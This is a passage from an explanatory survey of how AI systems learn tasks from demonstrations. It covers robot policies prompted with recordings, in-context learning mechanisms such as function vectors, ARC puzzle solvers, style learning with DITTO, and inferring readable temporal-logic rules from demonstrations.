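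The model's average success rate on short tasks such as opening jars was 59% with one demonstration and 83% after ten small updates to its weights. A single update on one minute of data gave a success rate of 66.5% on a task held out from training. The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI takes this as a sign that the updates slightly rearrange what the model already knows.

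A robot could guess what to do with a closed jar on a table without seeing a demonstration, so the 59% alone does not show how much the demonstration contributed. Generalist AI also chose the tasks without regard to what was in the training data, so some may have resembled activities in that data. It describes skills learned from a prompt as more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning, although the robot could sometimes recover from mistakes.

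Users can also combine prompts. Generalist AI put two recordings in the model's memory, one of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and one of someone taking money out of it, with no transition between them. The robot did both in sequence and added movements that neither recording contained, such as changing its grip. People could build longer tasks this way from a collection of short recordings, but memory is limited, and two 12-second demonstrations would leave only six seconds for what the robot is seeing now.

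The demonstration can even come from a simulator. Generalist AI recorded a task in simulation, put the recording in the prompt, and had a real robot perform the task with objects of different sizes in different positions, although the model's training data contained no simulated scenes. In some cases, the robot could also copy a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. These are individual examples without success rates, so they don't show how often such prompts work.

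### Giving demonstrations to a general model

A general vision-language model has broad knowledge of objects and everyday activities, even without training in robot control. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to real robot arms through a system called GPT-Policy. The model receives the instruction, selected frames from the demonstration and the current camera images, and replies with a command, such as a position for the gripper. Ordinary control software checks whether the arm can reach that position, moves it there and returns new images.

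The experimenters tried each task three times in each condition:

| Task | No demonstration | Video only | Video with recorded movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (person) | not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (person) | not tested |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (robot) | 3 of 3 |
| Pull out a plug and put it back | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (robot) | 2 of 3 |

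For the plug task, the paper's results table lists two successes with recorded movements, but a sentence in the text gives none. Two is more likely, because recorded movements gave the best result on both tasks according to the text, and Huang and colleagues also report two.

The videos of people contained no robot actions, so they could help only by showing how to approach the task, such as where to grip the towel. For the bottle, the model saw only 13 frames of video, but the recorded movements added 205 samples of the arms' positions and commands, which filled in what happened between the frames. With three trials per condition, only large effects could be detected. The system was also slow, averaging 19 minutes per attempt at the towel even with the video, and the robot's two arms repeatedly collided.

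*RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model but has it specify every small movement of the arm. The system puts 12 short blocks from different parts of the demonstration in the prompt. Each block contains some actions, the images before and after them, and a brief report of what the arm did. Another 12 blocks show the robot's own earlier actions in the same format, so the model can compare what it has tried with what the demonstrator did. On four simulated tasks, the system scored 80 out of 100 with this even split, but 61 when 22 blocks came from the demonstration and two from the robot's own experience.

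Liu and colleagues tested a real robot arm on putting a peg in a hole, folding a towel and building a small bridge, with five trials of each. The average score rose from 14 without a demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. These scores include partial credit. With three demonstrations, the robot put the peg in the hole in only two of five trials, but it got half the points in the other three for picking up the peg.

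In the towel test, the model copied its demonstrations closely. With three demonstrations, it scored 100 on the towel it had seen and 90 on a new one, but only 40 on a larger one. The goal was still a diagonal fold, which the model could presumably have described in words, but it did not reliably adapt the movement to the larger size. This is a milder form of the mistake of returning to an object's old position.

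RoboICL averaged 50.64 over 30 simulated tasks, compared with 33.68 for the best competing system in the paper. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *看一遍就会* (2026) that a newer system has reached 39.56. But eight of the 30 tasks had no demonstrations, so part of RoboICL's lead came from how it controls the arm and keeps track of earlier actions.

A smaller comparison on ten tasks better shows what one demonstration adds, because RoboICL ran both with and without it. The average rose from 45.6 to 60.6, but two tasks account for all of the gain. Building a tower went from 16 to 100, and folding clothes from 4 to 84. The average for the other eight fell slightly, and sorting objects dropped from 100 to 71. Adding the demonstration also cut the space for the robot's own experience by about half, which may have caused some of the losses. Each task had only five trials.

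Other results with general models are also mixed. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites an evaluation in which one demonstration did not improve overall performance when a language model controlled the robot directly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports strong results when GPT-6 Astra chose what to keep from the available demonstrations, but the benefit depended on how closely they covered the test tasks. A demonstration seems to help most when the model lacks a workable procedure, as with the tower, and can hinder a model that already has one.

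### Does the ability have to be trained?

Generalist AI says that GEN-1.5's ability to follow a demonstration emerged from ordinary training to predict the next actions. But Paxton, who writes a robotics newsletter, argues in an article covering GEN-1.5 and other systems that this ability does not seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and that they often need specific training for it. Most of the evidence from other robot policies supports his view. ICRT, Skild AI's large model S1, and the policy from Patel and colleagues were all trained with demonstrations in their input.

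The two positions may be closer than they sound. Someone who packs 20 boxes in a row has, in effect, recorded a demonstration for each box after the first. A model that learns to predict the packer's next movement can predict it better by using the earlier boxes, even though nobody has sorted the recording into pairs. Generalist AI suggests that repetition in physical work may explain the ability. It also hypothesizes that physical activities come in bursts and that a few are very common while many are rare, a pattern that researchers have linked to in-context learning in language models. Generalist AI has tested neither idea. One way to test the first would be to train the same model on recordings without repeated activities.

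Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* that a model can learn from a demonstration in its prompt without having been trained on robot data. They used TabICLv2, which was trained to fill in missing values in tables of numbers. Their system, TabAct, turns each moment of a demonstration into a row containing numbers for the camera images, the arm position and the next eight actions. The current scene becomes a new row with the actions missing, and the frozen model predicts them.

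With one demonstration, TabAct succeeded in 62.7% of trials on new tasks from three LIBERO suites, compared with 27.2% for the best of three policies trained on robot demonstrations for this purpose. With five demonstrations, TabAct's success rate rose to 81.3%. Another test kept the starting scene the same and changed only the demonstration, so the robot could not guess the task from the scene. It achieved the demonstrated goal 75.6% of the time.

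The robot-trained policies had only seven training tasks in each suite. On the suite where the goal varies, they succeeded in 86% to 90% of trials on their training tasks but in at most 3.3% on new ones. They had apparently learned to recognise familiar demonstrations but not to follow unfamiliar ones, which fits Patel and colleagues' finding that prompting needs many training tasks.

LIBERO also makes copying easy because the objects' positions barely change. On the same suite, a method that repeated the recorded action from the most similar moment succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for TabAct. On the suite that varies the layout, TabAct reached only 42.2%, while pi0.5 reached 52.0% without a demonstration of the new task. TabICLv2 was also trained to use examples, since it learned to predict a missing value from the other rows. The experiment shows that this training can come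 from outside robotics, but it doesn't show that a model can do without it.

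## How do language and video models infer a task from a few worked examples?

Large language models learn from ordinary text how to use examples. Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Canada:", the model will usually continue with "Ottawa", although nobody told it to name capitals. The two pairs also fit "name the largest city", which would make the answer Toronto. Adding "Australia: Canberra" would rule out that interpretation.

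### Inferring a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) gave an early account of how this works. Each training document has a hidden theme or structure that affects what comes next. To predict the words of a biography well, for example, a model has to recognise early on that it is reading a biography. When the model later receives a list of pairs, it uses the same skill to infer the hidden task that best explains them. This account applies Bayesian goal inference to text, with the training documents supplying the prior.

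A list of unrelated pairs doesn't resemble a normal document, though, and the jumps between pairs could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of text, that the model still infers the right task as the examples accumulate, provided each example reveals more about the task than the jumps obscure. They also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden themes, and the networks learned to use examples without training on lists of pairs. Generalist AI explains GEN-1.5 similarly, but with repetition in physical work in place of themes in documents.

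A model may also learn less from the examples than it appears to. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones and found that accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The examples still showed what the inputs looked like and which answers were possible, and the model could apparently match inputs to answers using what it had already learned.

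More recent work with images finds that examples can do more than teach the answer format. Vision-language models often answer from expectation, so a model may well say that a dog drawn with five legs has four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested whether examples could correct such answers. If examples taught only the format, they should help about equally whether or not the picture contradicted the model's expectations. On the hardest set of questions, 16 examples raised accuracy in every model family, with gains ranging from 9.7 percentage points for Qwen3-VL to 30.3 for Qwen3.5. Larger Qwen3-VL models gained more than smaller ones. Simple questions left less room for improvement because accuracy on them was already high without examples.

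### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the place where a model stores the task once it has read the examples. They examined its attention heads, the small components that carry information from one word to another. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, their procedure was as follows:

1. They gave the model many prompts with correct pairs, such as "hot: cold", and recorded each head's average output at the point where the model was about to answer.
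2. They shuffled the answers so that the pairs no longer showed a task. Then they replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.
3. They took the few heads with the largest effect and added up their averages. The sum is the function vector.

When Todd and colleagues added this vector to the model's internal activity on a prompt with no examples, the model often gave the opposite of the last word. It could do so even when that word ended an ordinary sentence. The vector therefore represents the task separately from the examples and their format. The researchers could sometimes build the vector for a combined task by adding and subtracting the vectors for simpler ones.

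A competing explanation was that models learn from examples using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off each kind of head in turn. Removing the function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

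A function vector resembles the concept vector that Netanyahu and colleagues searched for. But like Li's task vectors for pi0, it comes from averaging the model's activity, so it works only for tasks the model can already do.

### Puzzles with no instructions

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, tests how well a system can work out an unfamiliar task. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change, and a new grid to which the solver must apply the same change. There are no written instructions. A miniature puzzle of this kind, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty cell, could look like this:

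```
Example 1          Example 2          New grid

R . .    . . .     . B .    . . .     R . .
. . . -> . . .     . R . -> . B .     . . B -> ?
. . B    R . B     . . .    . R .     B . .
```

Both examples fit at least two rules. Under the first, which most people would give, the coloured cells fall until they land on something, so the red cell in the new grid would drop to the middle row and rest on the blue one. Under the second, each column slides down as one piece until its lowest coloured cell reaches the bottom, so the red cell would stay at the top, because there is already a blue cell at the bottom of its column. A third example with a gap in a column would distinguish the two rules.

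One way to solve such puzzles is to write candidate programs and run them on the examples. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, built a solver of this kind. They first wrote a small programming language with 103 operations, such as filling an area with a colour. The solver then ranked programs by

P(program | examples) ∝ P(program) · [1 if it reproduces every example, otherwise 0]

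P(program) is the prior, which the solver learned from programs that had worked on other puzzles. The second factor eliminates any program that gets even one cell wrong. In the miniature puzzle, both rules would pass, so the choice between them would depend entirely on P(program).

The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 103 operations, there are more than 11 billion ways to choose five in a row. If the search could be limited to the ten relevant operations, there would be only 100,000. The solver searched for 12 minutes per puzzle and could offer three answers to each, but it got only 18 of 183 test puzzles right. Acquaviva and colleagues also had to keep adding operations to the language and could not be sure that it covered every puzzle.

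*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program-search system that uses no neural network. AlexNot looks for programs that describe the examples as compactly as possible, repeatedly changing and testing the most promising candidates. It solves 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

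The other main approach is to train a network on the puzzle's own examples just before solving it. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trains a small network from scratch on the example pairs from all the puzzles, including the ones it will have to solve, but keeps the answers to the test grids hidden. Training takes an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Each puzzle has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the network's weights. Like a concept vector, this list is the part of the input that specifies which puzzle's rule to apply. The network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2.

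### Scores in late 2026

Large general models now solve almost all of these puzzles. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that runs the tests, with those that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* for the standard set-up:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's memory tools | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
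| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Much cheaper systems have also caught up on ARC-AGI-2. The best score in the foundation's yearly competition, where winning programs have to run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

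ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, has no examples. It is a set of small games in which the system sees a grid and a list of legal moves, and must play to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with people new to the game. Models that do well on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 can still fail at these games. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

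The large gap between the last two columns of the table comes from a difference in memory. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the developer's tools, it also keeps its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, noted objects, rules and plans under the standard conditions in its own compact algebraic shorthand. With the developer's tools, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

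Writing programs helps in these games too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with this system. The system also reran games with low scores and kept the better result. The model's weights were unchanged, so the improvement came from the system, which made the model state its guess about the rules precisely enough to test.

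### Putting the puzzles into words

ARC shows each task through examples without describing it. To test whether the tasks are hard to describe, Acquaviva and colleagues recruited 323 people online and used 400 puzzles from the original ARC. One person, the describer, saw the example grids and wrote instructions in three parts: what to expect in the input, how big the output should be, and what to do. A different person, the builder, saw only those instructions and a new input grid, and had to draw the output.

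At least one builder succeeded from the words alone on 354 of the puzzles (88%), though this is a generous measure. The describers could also read earlier descriptions of the same puzzle, and the experimenters discarded any description whose writer could not draw the right answer. Even so, individual builders got the output right only about half the time.

The builders did not get better with practice, probably because they had no control over the descriptions they received. To see what made a description work, the experimenters labelled 532 phrases from successful ones. They did not make the same analysis of the failures, so what those lacked is a matter of inference. The successful descriptions contained much more than steps to carry out. Two other kinds of phrase were about as common:

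- Framing, which tells the builder what sort of thing to look for. In the miniature puzzle this could be "think of the coloured squares as bricks that fall".
- Validation, which gives the builder a way to check the result, such as "no brick should have an empty square under it".

The validation phrase would rule out the sliding-column rule, but "move the colours down to the bottom" would not. Describers also often explained a step twice in different words. A likely weakness of the failed descriptions is that they gave the steps without these extra clues, but nobody tested this by removing the clues from a description that worked.

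The program-writing solver was much worse than people at using the descriptions. With descriptions but no examples, it solved at most one of the 183 test puzzles, compared with 18 from examples alone. With both, and some extra training on the link between words and operations, it solved 22. The solver could use examples to reject a wrong program immediately, but it could use descriptions only to judge which programs were more likely. It also treated every phrase as part of the procedure, so it misread phrases meant for framing or validation. These results date from 2021 and reflect the language tools of that time.

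### Learning someone's writing style

An answer to an ARC puzzle is either right or wrong. The way a person likes their emails to sound is much harder to check, and people often struggle to describe it. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, teach a language model such preferences from fewer than ten samples of writing. Their method, DITTO, assumes that the person's own text is better than anything the model would write for the same request. Each sample can then be paired with as many of the model's drafts as needed:

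1. The computer briefly fine-tunes the model on the samples.
2. The model writes several drafts for each request that a sample answers. With seven samples and ten drafts for each, this gives 70 pairs in which the person's text is the better one.
3. The computer trains the model to prefer the better text in each pair.
4. The improved model writes new drafts, and the process repeats.

In each round, 70% of the pairs set a sample against a current draft and 20% set a sample against a draft from an earlier round. The other 10% compare two drafts and treat the later one as better. A later draft can be worse, but the drafts tended to improve from round to round. The older drafts help keep the model from reverting to earlier behavior, and the comparisons between drafts give it something to learn besides the samples.

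The training step uses direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs without a separate reward function. For a better text w and a worse text l, it minimises

−log σ(α · log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − α · log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a text, π₀ is the probability it gave that text just after the brief fine-tuning in step 1, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant α controls how far the model may move from that starting point. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the person's text and halves that of the draft, the loss falls to 0.22 with α = 1. DITTO teaches the model what to stop doing by lowering the probability of the drafts, while ordinary fine-tuning would only raise the probability of the samples.

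Shaikh and colleagues compared methods by win rate, which is how often a method's output was judged a better match for the author than another text. On emails, blog posts and news articles by particular authors, a small model, Mistral 7B, had a win rate 11 percentage points higher with DITTO than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 33.4 points higher than with only the author's samples in its prompt. With DITTO, it also scored 18 points higher than the much larger GPT-4 did with the samples in its prompt.

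In a second study, 16 people edited GPT-4's email drafts until they were satisfied, and DITTO learned from the edited emails. Its win rate was 23.9 points higher than that of samples in the prompt and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts in which the participants described what they wanted. The edited emails therefore conveyed the participants' preferences better than their descriptions did, though part of this advantage comes from DITTO's training, since neither kind of prompt changed the model's weights. Samples in the prompt had only a four-point advantage over the descriptions.

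DITTO's main assumption, that a person's writing samples are better than the model's drafts, is safest for matters of taste, where the person's own text is by definition close to what they want. It is weaker when the person writes in a hurry or is bad at the task, because a draft might then be better than the sample. The paper does prove that DITTO can outperform the demonstrator if, roughly, the samples fall well short of the best possible text and the trained model comes close to it.

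Later work also found that training captures style better than prompting, though it used far more text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked models to imitate well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred imitations by trained human writers when the model had only a prompt, but they preferred the model's after it was fine-tuned on an author's complete works. DITTO was designed for private people, who have no comparable body of writing to train on.

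### Examples in pictures and video

Models that work with images and video have been slower to learn from examples. *Show Me Examples* (July 2026), which predates GPT-6, reports that even the largest commercial models failed to infer a visual concept from a set of images.

*VideoNet* (2026) compares how well models and people recognise specialised actions in video. Non-experts judged whether a clip showed a given action, and the wrong clips showed similar actions. They were right about 65% of the time with no help, 69% with a written definition and 83% after watching a few example clips. The models gained little from the same examples, and the gains varied considerably between models. In an easier version, where the wrong clips were chosen at random, GPT-5.4 reached 81.0% with three examples and people reached 93.5%.

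Video can add more when a model has to act. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tested four models in interactive environments such as games, with or without recordings of someone else doing the task. The recordings helped when the models had only basic rules, but made almost no difference when experts had written out the mechanics and good strategies in detail. In CartPole, where the player keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, recordings could make performance worse. Models without a recording could balance the pole using what they already knew of physics, while errors in judging the pole's angle could destabilise models with a recording.

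Other models generate video instead of interpreting it. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) showed that Google DeepMind's Veo 3 could do many visual tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for, such as outlining objects or tracing a path through a simple maze. Veo 3 received a picture and a written instruction but no worked examples.

Video models have more difficulty when they must infer the task from context. *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether a model can infer what to generate from a user's feedback and unstated context. The best video models succeeded less than 10% of the time on the first turn and never on the second. In another experiment, a separate vision-language model, Seed 2.0 Pro, interpreted the context and rewrote the instruction for the video model. Linking the two models more closely improved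 the results, though success rates remained modest. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in understanding what the user wants, before any video is generated.

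## Can demonstrations be turned into rules that people can read?

The program-writing solver for ARC puzzles had one advantage over a concept vector or a function vector, because anyone who knew its programming language could read the rule it found. Roboticists have tried to get similarly readable rules from demonstrations by inferring a logical formula. A person can inspect the formula, and a computer can use it to check whether the task was performed acceptably.

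A planner can also build a robot's behaviour directly from the formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that the plan is correct only relative to the formula, how its terms match objects in the scene, and the model of what the robot's actions do. If the formula is wrong, the robot will do the wrong thing even though the plan satisfies the formula.

### Rules that chance would rarely satisfy

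Many of these systems use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A rule for setting a table could be that the bowl stays off the table until the plate is in place.

The same demonstrations usually fit many rules, including useless ones that almost any behaviour would satisfy. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, therefore look for a rule that the demonstrations satisfy far more often than random actions would. Suppose there are n demonstrations, a share p of them satisfies the rule, and random actions satisfy it with probability q. The rule's score is

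exp(n · [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))])

or zero if p is less than q. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, this simplifies to (1/q)ⁿ. With five demonstrations, a rule that random actions satisfy half the time scores 32, and one that they satisfy a tenth of the time scores 100,000. Even if one of the five demonstrations broke the stricter rule, it would still score about 910. The score agrees with the size principle. On the five-by-five board, a randomly placed square lands on a diagonal a third of the time, so each diagonal example multiplies the score by 3.

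Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried turning demonstrations into readable rules in a small simulated grid. The robot already had a rule to reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. Five demonstrations added a condition, that a robot that had stepped in blue water must dry off on a brown tile before recharging. Their program searched 930 candidate rules in about 95 seconds and found exactly this condition. The robot could then join the old and new rules with "and".

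Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show why they prefer rules to rewards here. A reward learned from demonstrations led a simulated robot to recharge and avoid lava, but when they removed one recharging tile, the path with the highest total reward ran through lava. The rule "never touch red" still forbade that path. This is a single example, and they acknowledge that changing how heavily the robot discounts future rewards could avoid the problem. Rules of this kind are either satisfied or broken, so they cannot directly express a goal such as running as fast as possible.

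Calculating how often random actions satisfy a rule can be slow for long tasks. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) presents a version of the method whose running time grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the task.

### Setting a dinner table

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler estimate of how likely a demonstration is to satisfy a rule by chance, one that needs no model of random actions. It treats each condition in a rule as a coin toss, so adding a condition doubles the probability the rule gives to each demonstration that satisfies it. The rules combine things that must always hold, steps that must eventually happen, and steps that must come before others.

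They tested the method on setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces while keeping clear of a centrepiece. Some settings stacked a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl, which had to go down in that order. With one choice of prior, the program found the correct rule every time. With another prior and all 71 demonstrations, it added an unintended condition that the fork must go down before the spoon.

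The fork happened to go down first in 67 of the 71 demonstrations. The program lets each exception cancel four demonstrations that fit, so the four exceptions cancelled only 16 of the 67. A robot following the extra condition would still set the table correctly, but it would reject some acceptable ways to set it. For example, if the fork were out of reach, the robot could not start with the spoon.

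More demonstrations do not remove a habit like this. Comparing the rule with chance can show that the order was probably not random, but people often do things in a regular order for reasons unrelated to the goal. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), the system can also learn from examples marked as unacceptable. These give it evidence about what the task forbids as well as what people usually do.

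### PARCC and the arrangement of objects

Cuellar, Siu and Shah drew on both methods for their box-packing study. Their language for rules about where objects go, PARCC (positionally augmented region connection calculus), extends an older logic for describing whether regions touch or overlap. It represents every object as a flat rectangle with a position, a size and a class, such as "orange" or "can".

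PARCC has two basic relations, each with a compass direction:

- **Separate from.** "Oranges are east of cans" means that every orange lies entirely to the east of every can.
- **Touching.** "Oranges touch oranges to the north" means that every orange has at least one other orange against its north side.

Rules can combine these relations with "and", "or" and "not", as in "every orange touches another orange to the north or south". Because the rules are about classes, they apply to a new box with a different number of oranges and cans.

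The program first lists every rule, up to a maximum length, that all the demonstrations satisfy. It skips any rule that follows from a simpler one already on the list. To shorten the search, the experimenters allowed only rules that involved one class at a time and used either touching or separation, but not both. The program checked about 49,000 rules per person in 4.5 seconds. When they let it mix classes more freely, it checked about 470,000 in a minute and found the same rules.

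Next, the program discards rules that the demonstrations could easily have satisfied by accident. It makes 100 new layouts by scattering the objects from the demonstrated layouts at random, and uses them to estimate the probability that an object satisfies each rule. It then raises that probability to the power of the number of relevant objects in all the demonstrations, and keeps the rule if the result is below 0.05.

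Suppose a randomly placed orange satisfies a rule with probability 0.3. If the demonstrations contain two oranges, the chance that both satisfy the rule at random is 0.3², or 0.09, so the program drops the rule. With six oranges, the chance is 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, so the program keeps the rule. The six oranges can be in one layout or spread over several. Adding a second layout with two oranges to the first would lower the chance from 0.09 to about 0.008.

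The multiplication assumes that each object satisfies the rule independently of the others, which Cuellar and colleagues admit may not be realistic. For example, a single layout might have one can and five oranges, all east of the can. A random orange is east of the can about half the time, so the test gives 0.5⁵, or 0.03, and keeps the rule. But the can has a one in six chance (0.17) of being the westernmost of the six objects, which would put all five oranges east of it, so the test should have dropped the rule. A second layout with the same pattern would lower the true chance to about 0.03, so the error matters most when there are very few demonstrations.

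Another reason for caution is that the program applies the 0.05 cutoff to each rule separately. When it checks tens of thousands of rules, some unlikely ones may hold by accident.

### What people demonstrated, wrote and formalised

Cuellar and colleagues tested PARCC with 35 people aged 18 to 34. Each person saw eight layouts of red, green and blue rectangles inside an open box. The layouts followed 12 rules, which the experimenters did not reveal. Each person then made eight layouts of their own, following every pattern they had noticed, and described the patterns in plain language. After that, the experimenters taught them PARCC and asked them to write the patterns as formal rules.

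The table shows the percentage of people for whom each method recovered the planted rules, grouped in threes, with one rule per colour or pair of colours:

| Planted rules | Inferred from their layouts | Plain-language description | Their own formal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, such as blue north of red | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Touching an object of the same colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
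| Fitting into a corner formed by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Staying inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

People described the directions well, but almost nobody mentioned that the objects belonged in the box. Perhaps they thought it was too obvious to say, like the steps that Xu and Wu's students left out of their instructions. A layout includes such details even if the person doesn't think to mention them.

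A computer then made one new layout from the inferred rules and one from the person's own formal rules. People generally agreed that the layout from the inferred rules matched the patterns in their demonstrations, and disagreed that the layout from their own rules did. The results did not differ detectably between chance tests that used randomly scattered objects and those that used layouts other people had made before seeing any patterns, so people's usual ways of arranging objects do not seem to have misled the program much in this task.

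The gap between inferred and hand-written rules is large, but the people writing rules had only just learned PARCC and would probably have done better with practice. The comparison with plain language is fairer in that respect, but the experimenters had to judge which descriptions matched which rules, and they call this subjective.

The task also suited PARCC, because the experimenters had written the 12 patterns in it and people were reproducing patterns they had just seen instead of expressing their own preferences. Someone who cared about even spacing or a pleasing mix of colours could not have shown the program that. The objects were flat rectangles, so none could lean, roll or support another.

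Finally, the table shows how many planted rules each method found, but not any unintended rules it added. The ratings might not reveal those either, because a layout can match someone's patterns and also fit a rule they never had in mind, as with the fork and the spoon.

### Can people check the rules?

The main argument for formulas is that people can read them, but researchers have seldom tested this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable. None had tested whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret the formulas.

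They then ran such a test themselves. Sixty-two people saw a map for a simple game of capture the flag and a rule restricting how a robot could move. They had to decide whether the rule was valid, meaning that every path that obeyed it would win. If not, they had to say whether it allowed a losing path or ruled out every path. People were right 45% of the time on average. Half the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

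People tended to accept rules they should have rejected. Presenting the rule as indented English or a decision tree instead of symbols made no significant difference. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also titled *STL*, tested whether practice would help. Some of the 55 participants had to draw paths that obeyed the rule before answering, and a computer checked one group's paths. Participants chose between only two answers this time and were right 65% of the time on average, with no significant difference between the groups. The rules in both studies were long, with up to 97 symbols in the second. A short PARCC rule such as "cans are west of oranges" is surely easier to understand, but a full set of a dozen may not be.

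A formula is still useful to someone who cannot read it. Given two candidate rules, a computer can find a case that satisfies one and breaks the other, then ask the user whether that case is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot. One candidate rule requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. Another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The computer shows the user a case in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. If the user rejects it, the computer can eliminate the first rule.

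In tests with 36 target rules, the program always found the right one when it compared all the candidates (up to 5.1 million). After ten initial labelled examples, it needed fewer than seven questions on average. But the user was simulated and labelled every case correctly. Since the program eliminates every candidate that conflicts with a label, one mistaken answer from a real person could eliminate the right rule.

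### Rules written by a vision-language model

In all these methods, people had to define the basic terms of the rules in advance. A vision-language model can propose its own terms for each task, much as one did when writing candidate programs in Zandonati and colleagues' system. In *PDDL-ART*, Kamale and Berenson (2026) have such a model write the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format for planning problems. A PDDL description defines predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the gripper is holding the cap". It also lists what must be true before each action, what the action changes, how the scene starts, and what must be true at the end.

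The model receives one demonstration, with images and the recorded positions of the gripper and objects. It also receives the names of the available actions and a short text that describes the task and what counts as success. After it writes a first version, the system checks it in several steps and asks the model to correct any errors:

1. A parser checks that the PDDL is grammatical.
2. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
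3. The model compares the starting conditions with the first image, and the plan with the text.
4. A simulated robot carries out the plan. If an action fails, the model receives a report of what went wrong.
5. The system matches each of the robot's movements to a similar stretch of the demonstration and checks whether the same predicates hold in both.

One of the tasks is to unscrew an engine's oil cap, move it away and screw it back on. The cap is fastened at both the start and the end, so if the goal is just "the cap is fastened", the planner correctly returns an empty plan. This happened in four of ten trials with the first version written by an older model, GPT-o3. The model needs to define a new predicate for something the final image cannot show, such as whether the cap has been opened at least once. After the corrections, none of the plans were empty.

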